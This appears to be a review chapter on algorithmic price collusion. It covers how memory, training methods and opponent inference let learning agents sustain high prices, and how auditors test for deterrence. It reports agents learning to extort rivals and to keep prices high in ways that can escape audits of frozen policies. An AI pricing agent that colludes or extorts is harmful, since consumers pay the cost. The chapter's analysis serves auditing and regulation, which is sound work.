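Another way to recognise an undercut is to compare the two firms' last prices, because in an undercut only one of them is low. A programmer can write this comparison easily, but a network may not represent it in a form its output layer can use. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) trained a small language model with an added price-setting layer to compete in the standard market. They used only policy gradients, a method that raises the probability of actions followed by high rewards, and never observed collusion. In a simplified version of the task, every variant in which different situations shared one internal representation cut its price after a high-price state with probability 1.00. A control with a separate parameter for each situation did so with probability 0.01. The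 policy had received the relevant prices, but Arslan and colleagues conclude that no weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could isolate the condition "the rival cut and I did not", so the policy could not act on it.

### Fixed windows and attention

A policy with a fixed window can also carry out the four-period punishment if its window covers the last four periods. In the 15-price duopoly, four periods have about 2.6 billion possible histories, whereas the recurrent policy stores one number. A neural network can take the window as input without listing every history, but it still loses anything older than the window. In period 5 the undercut has left the window, but the recurrent state is still 0.41. A recurrent policy could learn to use that remainder to punish a repeat offender for longer. In Zai and Berry's spectrum market, agents with longer windows of past actions learned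 higher prices.

With attention, the network computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each past period i, and a query vector q for the current decision. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight on period i is

wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

and the network passes the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, to its next layer. An undercut 50 periods ago can receive as much weight as one from yesterday, while a recurrent state that shrinks by a factor of 0.8 would retain about 0.00001 of it. The network still needs to know how long ago each event happened, so designers add position information to the inputs. It must also distinguish undercuts from punishments, but it can look back to see which low price came first.

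Attention needs more computation as the record grows, because the network compares every stored period each time it makes a decision. A recurrent update takes the same amount of computation in period 10,000 as in period 1. Decisions are easier for an auditor to replay with attention, because the auditor needs only the inputs still in the network's window and doesn't have to rebuild a hidden state.

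### When the rival's actions are hidden

A policy can respond to its rival without receiving the rival's prices. In the standard market, a firm charging 1.925 sells 0.365 units a period if its rival also charges 1.925, and 0.216 if the rival cuts to 1.66. The firm can recover the rival's price exactly by inverting the demand formula:

p₂ = 2 − 0.25 × ln[ A(1/q₁ − 1) − 1 ], where A = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25)

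A network doesn't need this formula if it learns to lower its price after an unexplained drop in its own sales or profit. In some runs, Arslan and colleagues had language models set prices from a text record that included each model's own sales but not the rival's price. They point out that the missing price could be worked out exactly from those sales.

Profit provides this channel only if it is an input to the policy. In the same study, trained agents used a table whose entries depended only on past prices, so when the experimenters hid the rival's price, the frozen policy could not respond to a price cut by the rival.

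A market price can carry the same information. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, simulate two traders who each have to sell a block of shares by a deadline. Every sale pushes the price down for both:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − κVₜ + noise

The market price falls in proportion to the total number of shares sold in the period. A trader who sees only today's price can't tell how much the rival sold, because many combinations of past sales lead to the same price. If it also has yesterday's price and a record of its own trades, it can estimate the rival's sales. For example, if each share sold lowers the price by one penny, the price fell by 30 pence and the trader sold 10 shares, then the rival sold about 20. This fits Koulouris and Campajola's finding that agents reached outcomes better for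 them than competition much more often once they could use recent prices and their own past actions.

Random shocks make the inference less reliable and bring back the false alarms of Green and Porter's cartel. A recurrent state can help by averaging several noisy signals before it crosses the threshold for punishment. The main lesson for an auditor is that a policy may still respond to rivals even if its inputs don't include their prices.

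### Training through time

To train a recurrent policy, the algorithm first plays out a sequence of periods and records the profits. With a policy gradient, it then adjusts the weights in the direction

Σₜ Gₜ × ∇ log π(pₜ | hₜ)

Gₜ is the discounted profit from period t onwards, π(pₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the price it charged, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The algorithm usually subtracts a baseline from Gₜ, so that prices followed by better-than-expected profits become more likely.

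The hidden state hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁, which depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on. Backpropagation through time treats these periods as layers of one deep network with shared weights, and applies the chain rule from the last period back to the first. A profit earned after a well-timed punishment can therefore change the weights that stored the undercut several periods earlier.

Training multiplies the gradient by a factor at each step back in time. For the one-number timer the factor is 0.8 per period, so 10.7 per cent of the gradient is left after ten periods and about 0.001 per cent after fifty. In a simple recurrent network the factors can also exceed 1, and then the gradient grows out of control. A GRU with an update gate near 0.01 has a factor of about 0.99, which leaves 61 per cent of the gradient after fifty periods and so helps the network learn long memories as well as hold them.

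Training on long sequences takes a lot of computer memory, so programmers often truncate the gradient calculation. They run the network for, say, 20 periods, update the weights, and start the next 20 from the last hidden state, without passing gradients back to the earlier periods. The network can still hold information for longer than 20 periods. But training no longer directly rewards it for storing something in period 5 that becomes useful in period 30, so it has to develop memory that long by extending shorter memories.

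Episodes limit memory more strictly, because the hidden state usually resets at the start of each one and nothing from before the reset can then affect the price. A policy trained on 100-period episodes has also never handled a state built from 1,000 periods, so its behaviour late in a long deployment may differ from anything seen in training.

If every episode has the same length, a recurrent network can in principle count the periods and learn to undercut at the end. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) avoided this by ending training episodes with probability 0.1 after each step, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9.

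### Why memory alone usually leads to defection

The prisoner's dilemma is a good test of whether a network learns to use its memory, because agents can sustain cooperation in equilibrium only by making it depend on past play. Agents that learn separately usually fail this test. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) describes unconditional defection as the typical result when standard agents maximise their own return.

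At the start of training, both networks cooperate about half the time, whatever happened before. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1/3, mutual defection gives 0, a lone defector gets 2/3 and a lone cooperator loses 1/3. Against a random opponent, defecting averages a reward of 1/3 and cooperating averages 0. The opponent never retaliates, so the gradient favours defection after every history, and both networks move towards it. Soon they rarely cooperate, so neither gets the experience it needs to learn that cooperation brings a reward. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary learners could reach tit-for-tat if they started close enough to it, but never did so from near-random policies.

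Baker makes a related argument about variety among opponents. A learner that faces tit-for-tat in half its games and a permanent defector in the other half has to watch its opponent and follow its lead. Two selfish learners that train only against each other soon become permanent defectors, so neither gains anything by tracking the other's moves. Cooperation was an equilibrium in Baker's version of the game, since a grim trigger needs a discount factor of only 0.5 and the effective discount factor was 0.9, but selfish recurrent agents still converged to defection.

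How, then, do Q-learners in pricing experiments learn to respond to undercuts? Part of the answer is the learning rule. Bertrand and colleagues trace the path of a Q-learner with one period of memory that plays against a copy of itself:

- At the start, both copies always defect. Only the estimate for defecting after mutual defection changes, and it falls towards what permanent defection earns.
- The estimate for cooperating in that situation started too high and stays there, because nobody has tried it. Eventually it is the higher of the two, so both copies cooperate. They still defect after mutual cooperation, and play alternates between the two outcomes.
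- The alternation lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, until the untouched estimate for continuing to cooperate is higher. Both copies now play Pavlov, and the rewards they earn keep them there.

The learner shifts to cooperation when defection earns less than it had estimated. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6, Bertrand and colleagues found that cooperation never appeared when the exploration rate was 0.2. They also trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network but has no hidden state. After initial training against a random opponent, it reached the Pavlov strategy at around iteration 6,000.

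Their proof relies on the copies sharing one table. After mutual defection, both copies use the same entries, so they switch to cooperation in the same period and neither gets the low payoff from cooperating alone. Two firms with separate programs are not guaranteed to switch together, although Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperate most of the time.

Arslan and colleagues compared policy gradients and Q-learning on the same table. They called an outcome collusive if the rival cut its price after a forced undercut and later recovered, the profit index was above 0.6, and the two firms earned similar profits. Policy gradients reached no such outcome in 265 final tests across 18 conditions, even though the table included the relevant state, while Q-learning did. Arslan and colleagues limit this conclusion to their training budget and configurations.

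They also found that keeping a collusive equilibrium is a different problem from finding one. When they installed one in the agent trained only by policy gradients, it survived in all 80 tests when the policy was nearly deterministic, and in none of five runs when the policy was more random. A firm that starts from a policy trained elsewhere might therefore sustain collusion that it would not have found through its own training.

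### Anticipating how the rival learns

One way out of mutual defection is to take the opponent's learning into account. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). An ordinary learner adjusts its weights θ₁ to lower its loss L₁, the negative of its expected return, against the opponent's present weights θ₂. A LOLA agent instead minimises

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − Δθ₂(θ₁)), with Δθ₂(θ₁) = η ∇L₂(θ₁, θ₂)

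where the gradient is with respect to θ₂ and η is the opponent's learning rate. This is the agent's loss after the opponent has taken one learning step. The size and direction of that step depend on θ₁, and the agent includes this dependence in its own gradient. Retaliation then has a visible benefit, because an opponent that suffers for defecting will adjust its weights towards cooperation.

LOLA works well when the policy is a table and often badly when it is a neural network. Zhao and colleagues traced the trouble to the fact that two networks with identical behaviour but different weights can receive very different updates. Their alternative, proximal LOLA (POLA), penalises changes in the policy's behaviour and leaves the weights free to move as far as necessary. Their results for policies with one period of memory show the difference:

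| Probability of cooperating after | Ordinary learner (table) | LOLA (table) | LOLA (neural network) | POLA (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Both cooperated | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

Zhao and colleagues then gave GRU policies the full history of each game. They trained the policies on 50-step games with a discount factor of 0.96, using ten random seeds. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, and defected with high probability against an opponent that always defected. LOLA agents often ended up always defecting. The results changed little when agents learned a model of the opponent from its actions instead of accessing its weights directly.

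So a GRU can learn reciprocity over a long history. But POLA plans only a few of the opponent's learning steps ahead. Aghajohari and colleagues tested trained POLA agents in the coin-collecting game against a search algorithm that approximates the best reply. The algorithm earned more by exploiting the agents than it would have by cooperating fully. POLA is also a weak model of accidental collusion, because a firm would have to program its software to predict and influence how a competitor's software learns.

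### Inferring the rival within an episode

Reciprocity can also emerge from ordinary reward maximisation if the opponents vary enough. Baker varied them by having agents share random fractions of each other's rewards during training, with only noisy information about who shared with whom. An agent had to work out from its opponent's behaviour whether it faced a friend. When these recurrent policies were later tested in the purely selfish game, they cooperated with each other and defected more against a permanent defector than against a permanent cooperator. Reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and knew it.

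In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards selfish and varied the opponents instead. Their learning agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one opponent. Each random opponent had five probabilities of cooperating, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agents received no label for the kind of opponent they faced.

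The "sequence model" in this study is a GRU with a hidden state of 128 numbers. Weis and colleagues trained it with either advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, or predictive policy improvement (PPI), a new method. PPI trains the GRU to predict the next action, observation and reward, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts probability towards actions with higher predicted returns. Agents trained with either method converged to cooperation across ten random seeds.

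Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead. In one, Weis and colleagues gave each agent a description of its opponent at the start of the game, which for a random opponent included its five probabilities. In the other, they removed the random opponents. For PPI, this change also replaced the initial training data with random action sequences, so the missing opponents may not account for the whole effect. The first change is more informative because the agents still met the same variety of opponents and differed only in not needing to infer anything from the history.

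Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation as a chain of three steps, and ran a separate experiment on each:

- **Adaptation.** An agent trained only against random opponents learns to identify its opponent from the first rounds and move to a best response within the same game. Its weights stay fixed while the hidden state does the learning, which is what "in-context" means.
- **Extortion.** Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent found that it could steer the frozen one into cooperating on unequal terms, and so take the larger share of the reward. With A2C it earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation pays. With PPI it earned about 0.9.
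- **Mutual extortion.** Two extortionate agents then trained against each other. Each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more within a game, and later weight updates reinforced the change.

The last step is the least secure, because pairs trained with A2C moved towards cooperation at first but, with some of the five random seeds, later fell back to defection. The separate experiments also show only that each step can happen. Weis and colleagues found better evidence that the steps occur together when they examined agents partway through the full training. These agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on.

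To recognise an opponent defined by five probabilities, the GRU has to accumulate evidence about how that opponent responds in each situation. The punishment timer can't do this because it holds only a decaying record of the last offence. The GRU's reciprocity may be harder to see in a log, because the agent's response to a defection depends on what it has already inferred about its opponent.

Applying these results to markets takes some care because the game has only two actions and the experimenters supplied the varied opponents. However, the training included no instruction to cooperate or to model a competitor's learning. A firm could reproduce much of the set-up by training a recurrent pricing program against varied simulated rivals, which is a sensible way to make the program robust.

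### Cooperation or collusion

Bertrand and colleagues observe that two research communities have studied this behaviour almost independently and judge it in opposite ways. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but reinforcement-learning researchers want agents to cooperate in social dilemmas, while economists consider cooperation between sellers harmful to consumers.

Whether coordination is desirable depends on whom it harms. The prisoner's dilemma affects only its players, so mutual cooperation leaves everyone better off. In the standard duopoly, Arslan and colleagues calculate that moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price of 1.925 raises the firms' joint profit from 0.446 to 0.675. It lowers consumer surplus, the value customers receive beyond what they pay, from 0.715 to 0.327, so customers lose about 1.7 times as much as the firms gain. Aghajohari and colleagues motivate their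 work with the example of two countries that hold each other to a limit on carbon emissions. The same form of memory could keep those countries to their agreement and keep two sellers at the monopoly price.

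## What happens when memory is removed, lengthened or restricted

If memory of the rival keeps prices high, removing that memory should lower them. Researchers have tested this by changing what the agents can see while keeping the market the same. In some markets prices fall. In others memory makes little difference or lowers prices, and some agents reach high prices without any record of their rivals.

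### Two traders selling the same asset

Koulouris and Campajola changed the agents' information in four steps. In their game, two agents each have 100 shares to sell over ten periods. The price starts at 10, and each share sold lowers it by 0.002 for everyone selling in that period and by 0.001 in all later periods.

A trader who waits sells after the rival has pushed the price down, so both want to sell early. In the Nash equilibrium, each sells about 19 shares in the first period and about 4 in the last. Both would do better if each sold ten shares in every period. Relative to selling everything at the starting price, the study's formulas give each trader a cost of about 13.66 under the Nash schedule and 13.00 under the even schedule. Even selling is therefore the counterpart of the monopoly price, and an outcome is supra-competitive if both traders' costs are below the Nash cost.

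| What the agent can use | Training episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing during the episode (it fixes all ten trades in advance) | Not comparable | Nash schedule |
| Current price, own remaining shares, time | 10,000 | Close to Nash |
| The same, with a strengthened price input | 20,000 | Mostly close to Nash |
| The same current information, plus past prices and own past trades | 10,000 to 60,000 | Often between Nash and even selling |

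The agents in the last three rows were Q-learners with neural networks. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten independent pairs of each kind and tested every pair on 500 further episodes. In a network they examined from the second row, the current price had almost no influence on the estimates. They redesigned the network and increased the price's influence, but most pairs still ended near the Nash cost, so the price's weak influence was not the main reason for that result.

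Access to history made a much larger difference. In many pairs, both traders' costs were below the Nash level. These traders started near the Nash schedule, sold more slowly once they had some history to read, and sped up at the end to finish on time. Longer training did not bring them to the even schedule.

The network that read the history was a Transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence, so the experiment doesn't show what a recurrent network would have learned. Training length probably doesn't explain the difference, because Koulouris and Campajola also trained the second group for longer and saw no significant change. But the last step changed both the network and its inputs. Running the same Transformer with a blank history would have separated the two effects.

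Conditions in the game were also unusually favourable to memory. The random part of the price movement was about a millionth of the effect of selling one share, so an agent could work out its rival's trades almost exactly from past prices and its own trades, whereas in a real market it would have to guess them.

It is less clear that the history readers were colluding. Both traders face a fixed last period, after which neither can be punished. Threats in earlier periods then stop being credible too, so punishment is unlikely to sustain this outcome in equilibrium. None of the four steps forced a trader to deviate. The reward formula also subtracts a penalty for the agent's own trade on top of the effect already in the price. If the programs used the formula as written, competitive play would cost only about 13.3, and some history readers might have learned to compete better than the agents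 that stayed near 13.66.

A second version of the game shows how much the appearance of cooperation depends on the benchmark. In this version, a trader's temporary effect on the price applies only to its own sales, and the Nash schedule starts with about 24 shares. Agents that fixed their trades in advance still followed a path close to the first game's Nash schedule. In the second game that path costs about 11.22, compared with 11.47 for Nash and 11.00 for even selling. Judged by cost, the agents seem to be about halfway to full cooperation, although they could not react to anything during the episode. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that the agents failed to learn the difference between the two games.

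### Longer histories in other markets

Zai and Berry varied the length of the history directly. In their wireless market, an established provider has its own radio band and two newcomers share another. Customers care about congestion as well as price. Each provider chooses from ten prices, using a neural network that takes all providers' prices from the last K rounds as input. On average across six simulations, agents with K = 0 settled on the lowest available price, the competitive outcome, while agents with longer histories charged more.

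The memory explanation predicts this pattern, but Zai and Berry did not test whether the agents punished price cuts. They also report the effect of history length only for price competition. Providers that chose quantities stayed close to the Nash equilibrium. In a simpler market without congestion, price-setting agents charged about 0.24 on average, roughly halfway between the Nash price of 0 and the monopoly price of 0.5. Quantity-setting agents each supplied about 0.33, the Nash quantity, instead of the 0.25 that would have maximised their joint revenue.

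Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, reach a very different result for quantity competition. They study firms that condition on the last L public signals and hold beliefs about each other's policies. A firm regularly tests its belief against what it has observed and replaces it if the test fails. Even a belief that passes may be replaced, with probability

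ξ^f(V)

where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted profit the firm expects, and f is an increasing function. If ξ is 0.01, a firm with f(V) = 1 drops a sound belief 1 per cent of the time, and a firm with f(V) = 2 only 0.01 per cent of the time. The least satisfied firm is therefore the most likely to upset the current outcome. In the long run, play favours equilibria in which the worst-off firm does as well as possible.

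Wang and Wu prove that a longer recall can raise this minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Intuitively, a policy with a longer memory can always ignore the older signals. They also prove that, with enough patience, recall and accurate signals, suitable settings of the learning rule make every long-run outcome more profitable than Nash for all the firms. This result holds in the limit where exploration and testing errors vanish, and it doesn't establish how long firms would take to reach such an outcome. Zai and Berry's quantity-setters used a different learning rule and stayed at Nash.

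More memory can reduce prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition (2024)*, Q-learning sellers set prices for different segments of customers, who arrive one at a time. When the sellers could also use last period's prices and the previous customer's segment, the level of collusion was much lower than without memory, possibly because the extra information greatly enlarges the Q-table, so each entry receives fewer updates.

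### Rivals with unequal memory

Competing firms are unlikely to buy software with exactly the same memory. Siegieda and Zawisza (2026) studied this case in *Memory Arms Race in Q-learning*. Two sellers of identical products take turns to change their prices, choosing from seven prices between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and the monopoly price is 1/2. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, later sorted 1,000 runs of each set-up by where prices ended:

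| Final pattern (share of runs) | Both one-period | One-period against none | One-period against two-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Fixed at 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Fixed at 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Fixed at 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Cycles of undercutting and recovery | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Average price over all runs | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

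When one seller had no memory, prices became more stable but mostly settled at 1/6. Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion, but at that price each seller earns 0.069 a period, barely more than the competitive benchmark of 0.061. In the tabulated results, prices in this set-up are also lower than those with equal memory, although Siegieda ranks them higher.

Another problem with the comparison is that a memoryless seller doesn't know what its rival is charging now. The sellers take turns, so the rival's last price is still in force when a seller chooses its own. The fall in prices could therefore come from the loss of current information as much as from the loss of history. Turn-taking may also matter in other ways, since Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, find that the effect of updating prices at different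 times depends on what agents know about their competitor's past prices.

The two-period memory is a better test because it adds the seller's own last price without removing current information. It doubled the share of runs that reached the monopoly price. The average price hardly changed, because the cycles that became less common had already averaged about 0.46. An investigator who looked only at average prices would miss most of this change.

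In *Oligopolistyczna zmowa cenowa przy użyciu algorytmu Q-learning*, a conference abstract on these set-ups, Siegieda (2026) warns of a "memory arms race" between firms. The simulations give only limited support for this. In the 5 per cent of runs with cycles, the seller with the longer memory earned 0.132 a period and its rival 0.059. In the other runs, the two charged nearly the same price. A longer memory therefore mostly raised both sellers' profits, so a firm has a reason to adopt it but little reason to fear a rival that does.

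### Agents that remember only their own prices

Harrington suggested that the right way to prohibit collusion in the simple market of Calvano and colleagues would be to ban conditioning on a rival's past prices. Courthoud (2021) tested such a ban in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, using Q-learners that saw only their own last price in a version of that market with five possible prices and stronger competition. Over 100 simulations, average prices and profits ended closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

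Courthoud then forced one agent to undercut. Its rival couldn't see the cut, so it kept charging the high price. The agent that had undercut lowered its price further in the next period and then returned to the high price. Its profit rose during the first cut and fell afterwards, so its own pricing had the effect of a punishment.

This can last because Q-learning's estimate of the value of undercutting includes the profit expected in later periods, and the agent has learned to follow a low price with an even lower one. A single trial of undercutting therefore looks unprofitable. To discover that it could skip this self-punishment, the agent would have to explore twice in a row. If it explores once in 1,000 periods, that happens about once in a million periods.

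The high price is not an equilibrium, however, because neither agent's price depends on the other's. When Courthoud retrained one agent against its frozen rival, the retrained agent learned to earn more. The behaviour fits the wording of Harrington's definition, since an agent that departs from the high price does earn less. But that loss comes from the agent's own mistake, which a better-trained competitor would not make. A forced price cut in an audit is therefore convincing evidence of deterrence only if the rival responds, so the auditor has to record each agent's reaction separately.

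Restricting memory in this way can even help coordination survive a change of partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners with one period of memory and then matched agents from different pairs, a situation similar to that of firms that train their software privately before using it in the market. The high prices disappeared, and the agents played the one-period Nash equilibrium instead. Further training could restore coordination, but only after many periods.

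Eschenbaum and colleagues explain this as overfitting, meaning that each agent had learned responses that suited only its training partner. With 20 possible prices, a policy that uses both firms' last prices must learn 400 situations, compared with 20 for a policy that uses only its own last price. A new partner can easily lead the first kind of policy into situations it has rarely seen. When Eschenbaum and colleagues restricted policies to their own last price, high prices survived the change of partner for some market settings. Those prices would still be vulnerable to a rival that learned to undercut them.

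So a rule that hides rivals' prices from pricing software could fail to prevent coordination, because self-punishment would still be possible and the rule may produce simpler policies that coordinate with a wider range of partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators look at whether firms coordinate on the design of their software.

### High prices with no record of past prices

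A Q-learner with no memory keeps one estimate for each action. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza show how two such learners can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma through a mechanism they call "spontaneous coupling".

Much as Bertrand and colleagues described, mutual defection first lowers both learners' estimates for defecting until cooperating looks better. These learners don't share a table, but their estimates have fallen together, so they switch at about the same time. Cooperating then brings high rewards, which seems to confirm that the switch was right. Later, one learner tries defecting, gets an even higher reward, and changes its action. The other soon follows, and the process starts again. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration (2023)* reports that phases of cooperation and defection alternate in this way when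 exploration is moderate.

The second learner returns to defection soon after the first, but only because cooperation is no longer rewarding. In a log, this could look like punishment.

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, find similar episodes between firms that care only about the current period's profit and so have no reason to fear punishment. Demand for firm i's product is A − Bpᵢ + Cpⱼ, and the firm believes that its rival's price will be α₀ + α₁pᵢ. It therefore charges

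pᵢ = (A + Cα₀) / (2(B − Cα₁))

If the firm believes its rival ignores its price, α₁ is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary best reply. If it believes its rival matches its price exactly, α₀ is 0 and α₁ is 1, and the formula gives the cartel price, A / (2(B − C)).

Both firms' prices contain small independent shocks. Occasionally these shocks move together for a while, and each firm's estimate of α₁ goes up. Both firms then raise their prices, which makes it look even more as if each follows the other. Prices climb quickly to about the cartel level. They stop rising there, the correlation fades, and prices drift back to the Nash level. The resulting price series looks like a cartel interrupted by price wars, although neither firm has responded strategically to the other.

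These high prices may be temporary even when they last a long time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion (2024)* argues that collusion between Q-learners without memory fails in the long run, but that simulations can end well before then. How the agents explore affects how long learning takes to converge. *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* describes agents that undercut each other, rebound together to a higher price, and sometimes get stuck at a high common price that they reach just as exploration fades.

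Sellers running identical software can keep prices high without any random exploration. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2021 finding by Hansen and colleagues that two copies of a deterministic algorithm always try the same price at the same time, so neither gets data on what it would earn by undercutting alone. This may explain why the UCB bandits in Bichler and colleagues' experiments kept prices high only when every seller used UCB.

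### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices can arise without either collusion or a failure to optimise. Many economists assume that one of the two must be present because, in cases like those without memory above, at least one agent has failed to find a better reply.

In one pricing model, a seller first adopts a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. A second seller then chooses its own pricing rule, which can be as simple as drawing a price from the same distribution every period. If this rule earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing would, both sellers end up with a substantial share of monopoly revenue. In the numerical results, average prices were at least about 74 per cent of the monopoly price.

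A small example gives the same figure. Suppose the monopoly price is 1, production costs nothing, and customers buy from the cheaper seller. The second seller draws its price at random, with a 0.37/p chance of a price of at least p for any p between 0.37 and 1. The first seller then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 on average, whichever price in that range it charges. A slight change to the distribution makes high prices a little more profitable, so the first seller learns to charge just under 1. It sells only when the second seller draws a price of 1, which happens 37 per cent of the time. The second seller makes the sale in all other periods and also earns about 0.37 on average, so together they earn about 0.74.

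The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than the first, but the first seller's algorithm would learn from those prices and start to cut its own. The second seller therefore has a reason to keep its prices high, even though nobody has programmed a threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of the first algorithm, neither seller could gain by replacing its software. They argue that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

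This doesn't contradict the earlier result that high prices cannot be an equilibrium when neither seller responds to the past. The second seller ignores history, but the first seller's algorithm keeps learning from it. This dependence on history is in the learning process, so an auditor who tests only a frozen copy of the first seller's policy would not find it.

An auditor therefore can't infer collusion just because a pricing program has memory, since agents with access to history may never learn to collude. Arslan and colleagues found this when they trained agents only by policy gradients. High prices also don't show that the programs remember their rivals. But if neither program responds to its rival, either through its policy or through continued learning, prices above the Nash level mean that at least one firm could earn more by changing its price. The auditor can look for that missed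 profit directly.

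## Whether the learned response really deters a deviation

A rival's response deters a firm from undercutting only if the firm loses more profit from the response than it gains by undercutting. To measure this, researchers force a trained agent to do something it would not do on its own, then add up its profit afterward. Several groups have run such experiments, some on the same kind of agent in the same market, and reached opposite conclusions.

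### The impulse-response test

Calvano and colleagues designed the version that most later studies copy:

1. Train two Q-learners until neither policy has changed for 100,000 periods, then freeze both.
2. Let the pair settle at its usual prices.
3. For one period, force one agent to charge the best reply to its rival's usual price. The rival sets its price at the same moment, so it can't react yet.
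4. Return the forced agent to its own policy and record both agents' prices.
5. Compare the forced agent's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the undercut.

They ran this test on 1,000 trained pairs. When a pair's usual price was 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, however large the undercut had been. The forced agent also charged a low price as soon as it regained control. In most cases both agents returned to their usual prices after five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time and typically reduced the forced agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent. No pair learned a grim trigger, because exploration would eventually have set it off.

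Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the undercut was unprofitable in 946, or 92 per cent. On average, the forced agent gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards.

The pattern is well established, but researchers disagree about what it means. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) point out in *Artificial Collusion* that non-collusive strategies can produce the same drop and return.

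Calvano and colleagues offer two further reasons to see the drop as punishment. One is that profits were higher where the rival cut its price by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.76 across training settings. But their figures suggest a simpler explanation. After an undercut, the rival charges about 1.53 if the usual price was 1.70 and about 1.57 if it was 1.93. The low price is nearly the same in both cases, so a higher usual price automatically means a larger percentage cut.

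Their other reason is that after a small undercut, both prices fall below the undercut price, which would not be expected of a system simply drifting back to its resting point. But a lookup table's entries for two neighbouring prices can be far apart, so a small disturbance can cause a large drop whether or not the drop is a punishment.

### Forced price rises and the return to high prices

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars just as price cuts do. If the response exists to deter undercutting, we might expect agents to treat a price rise differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the finding by forcing one agent up to the monopoly price. In 960 of their 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then returned to their usual levels.

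A grim trigger responds to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, therefore go too far in calling the punishment of price increases "inconsistent with any rational collusive strategy". Still, a firm that raises its price alone already loses customers to its rival, so there is nothing to deter. Epivent and Lambin also found agents that settled on outcomes worse than Nash and penalised departures from those, which a scheme for keeping prices high would not do.

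Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain the return to high prices by the structure of the policies. When two memory-one policies are frozen and deterministic, each of the 225 possible price pairs leads to exactly one next pair. Play must therefore end in an attractor, which is either a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents (89 per cent), all 225 starting points led to the same attractor, so these agents return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

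Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92 per cent of their pairs return from every starting point, and took this as evidence that the agents systematically restart cooperation. This doesn't establish whether the learned response deters a deviation, because a textbook punishment scheme can also have a single attractor. For example, under the one-period punishment at 1.473, every starting point leads to 1.925 within two periods, and the scheme deters undercutting at a discount factor of 0.95. But when there is a single attractor, the return after a deviation is not evidence of deterrence, since the pair would return from any starting point.

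A comparison with random policies supports this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of Q-tables with random values and disturbed them in the same way:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Returned exactly to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of starting points leading to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |

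Untrained policies returned to the earlier price in 70 per cent of trials. Training made the return faster and more reliable, which would help a pair recover from exploration but also makes any punishment shorter. A price chart that dips and recovers is therefore weak evidence of deterrence, and an auditor should calculate the profit from deviating instead.

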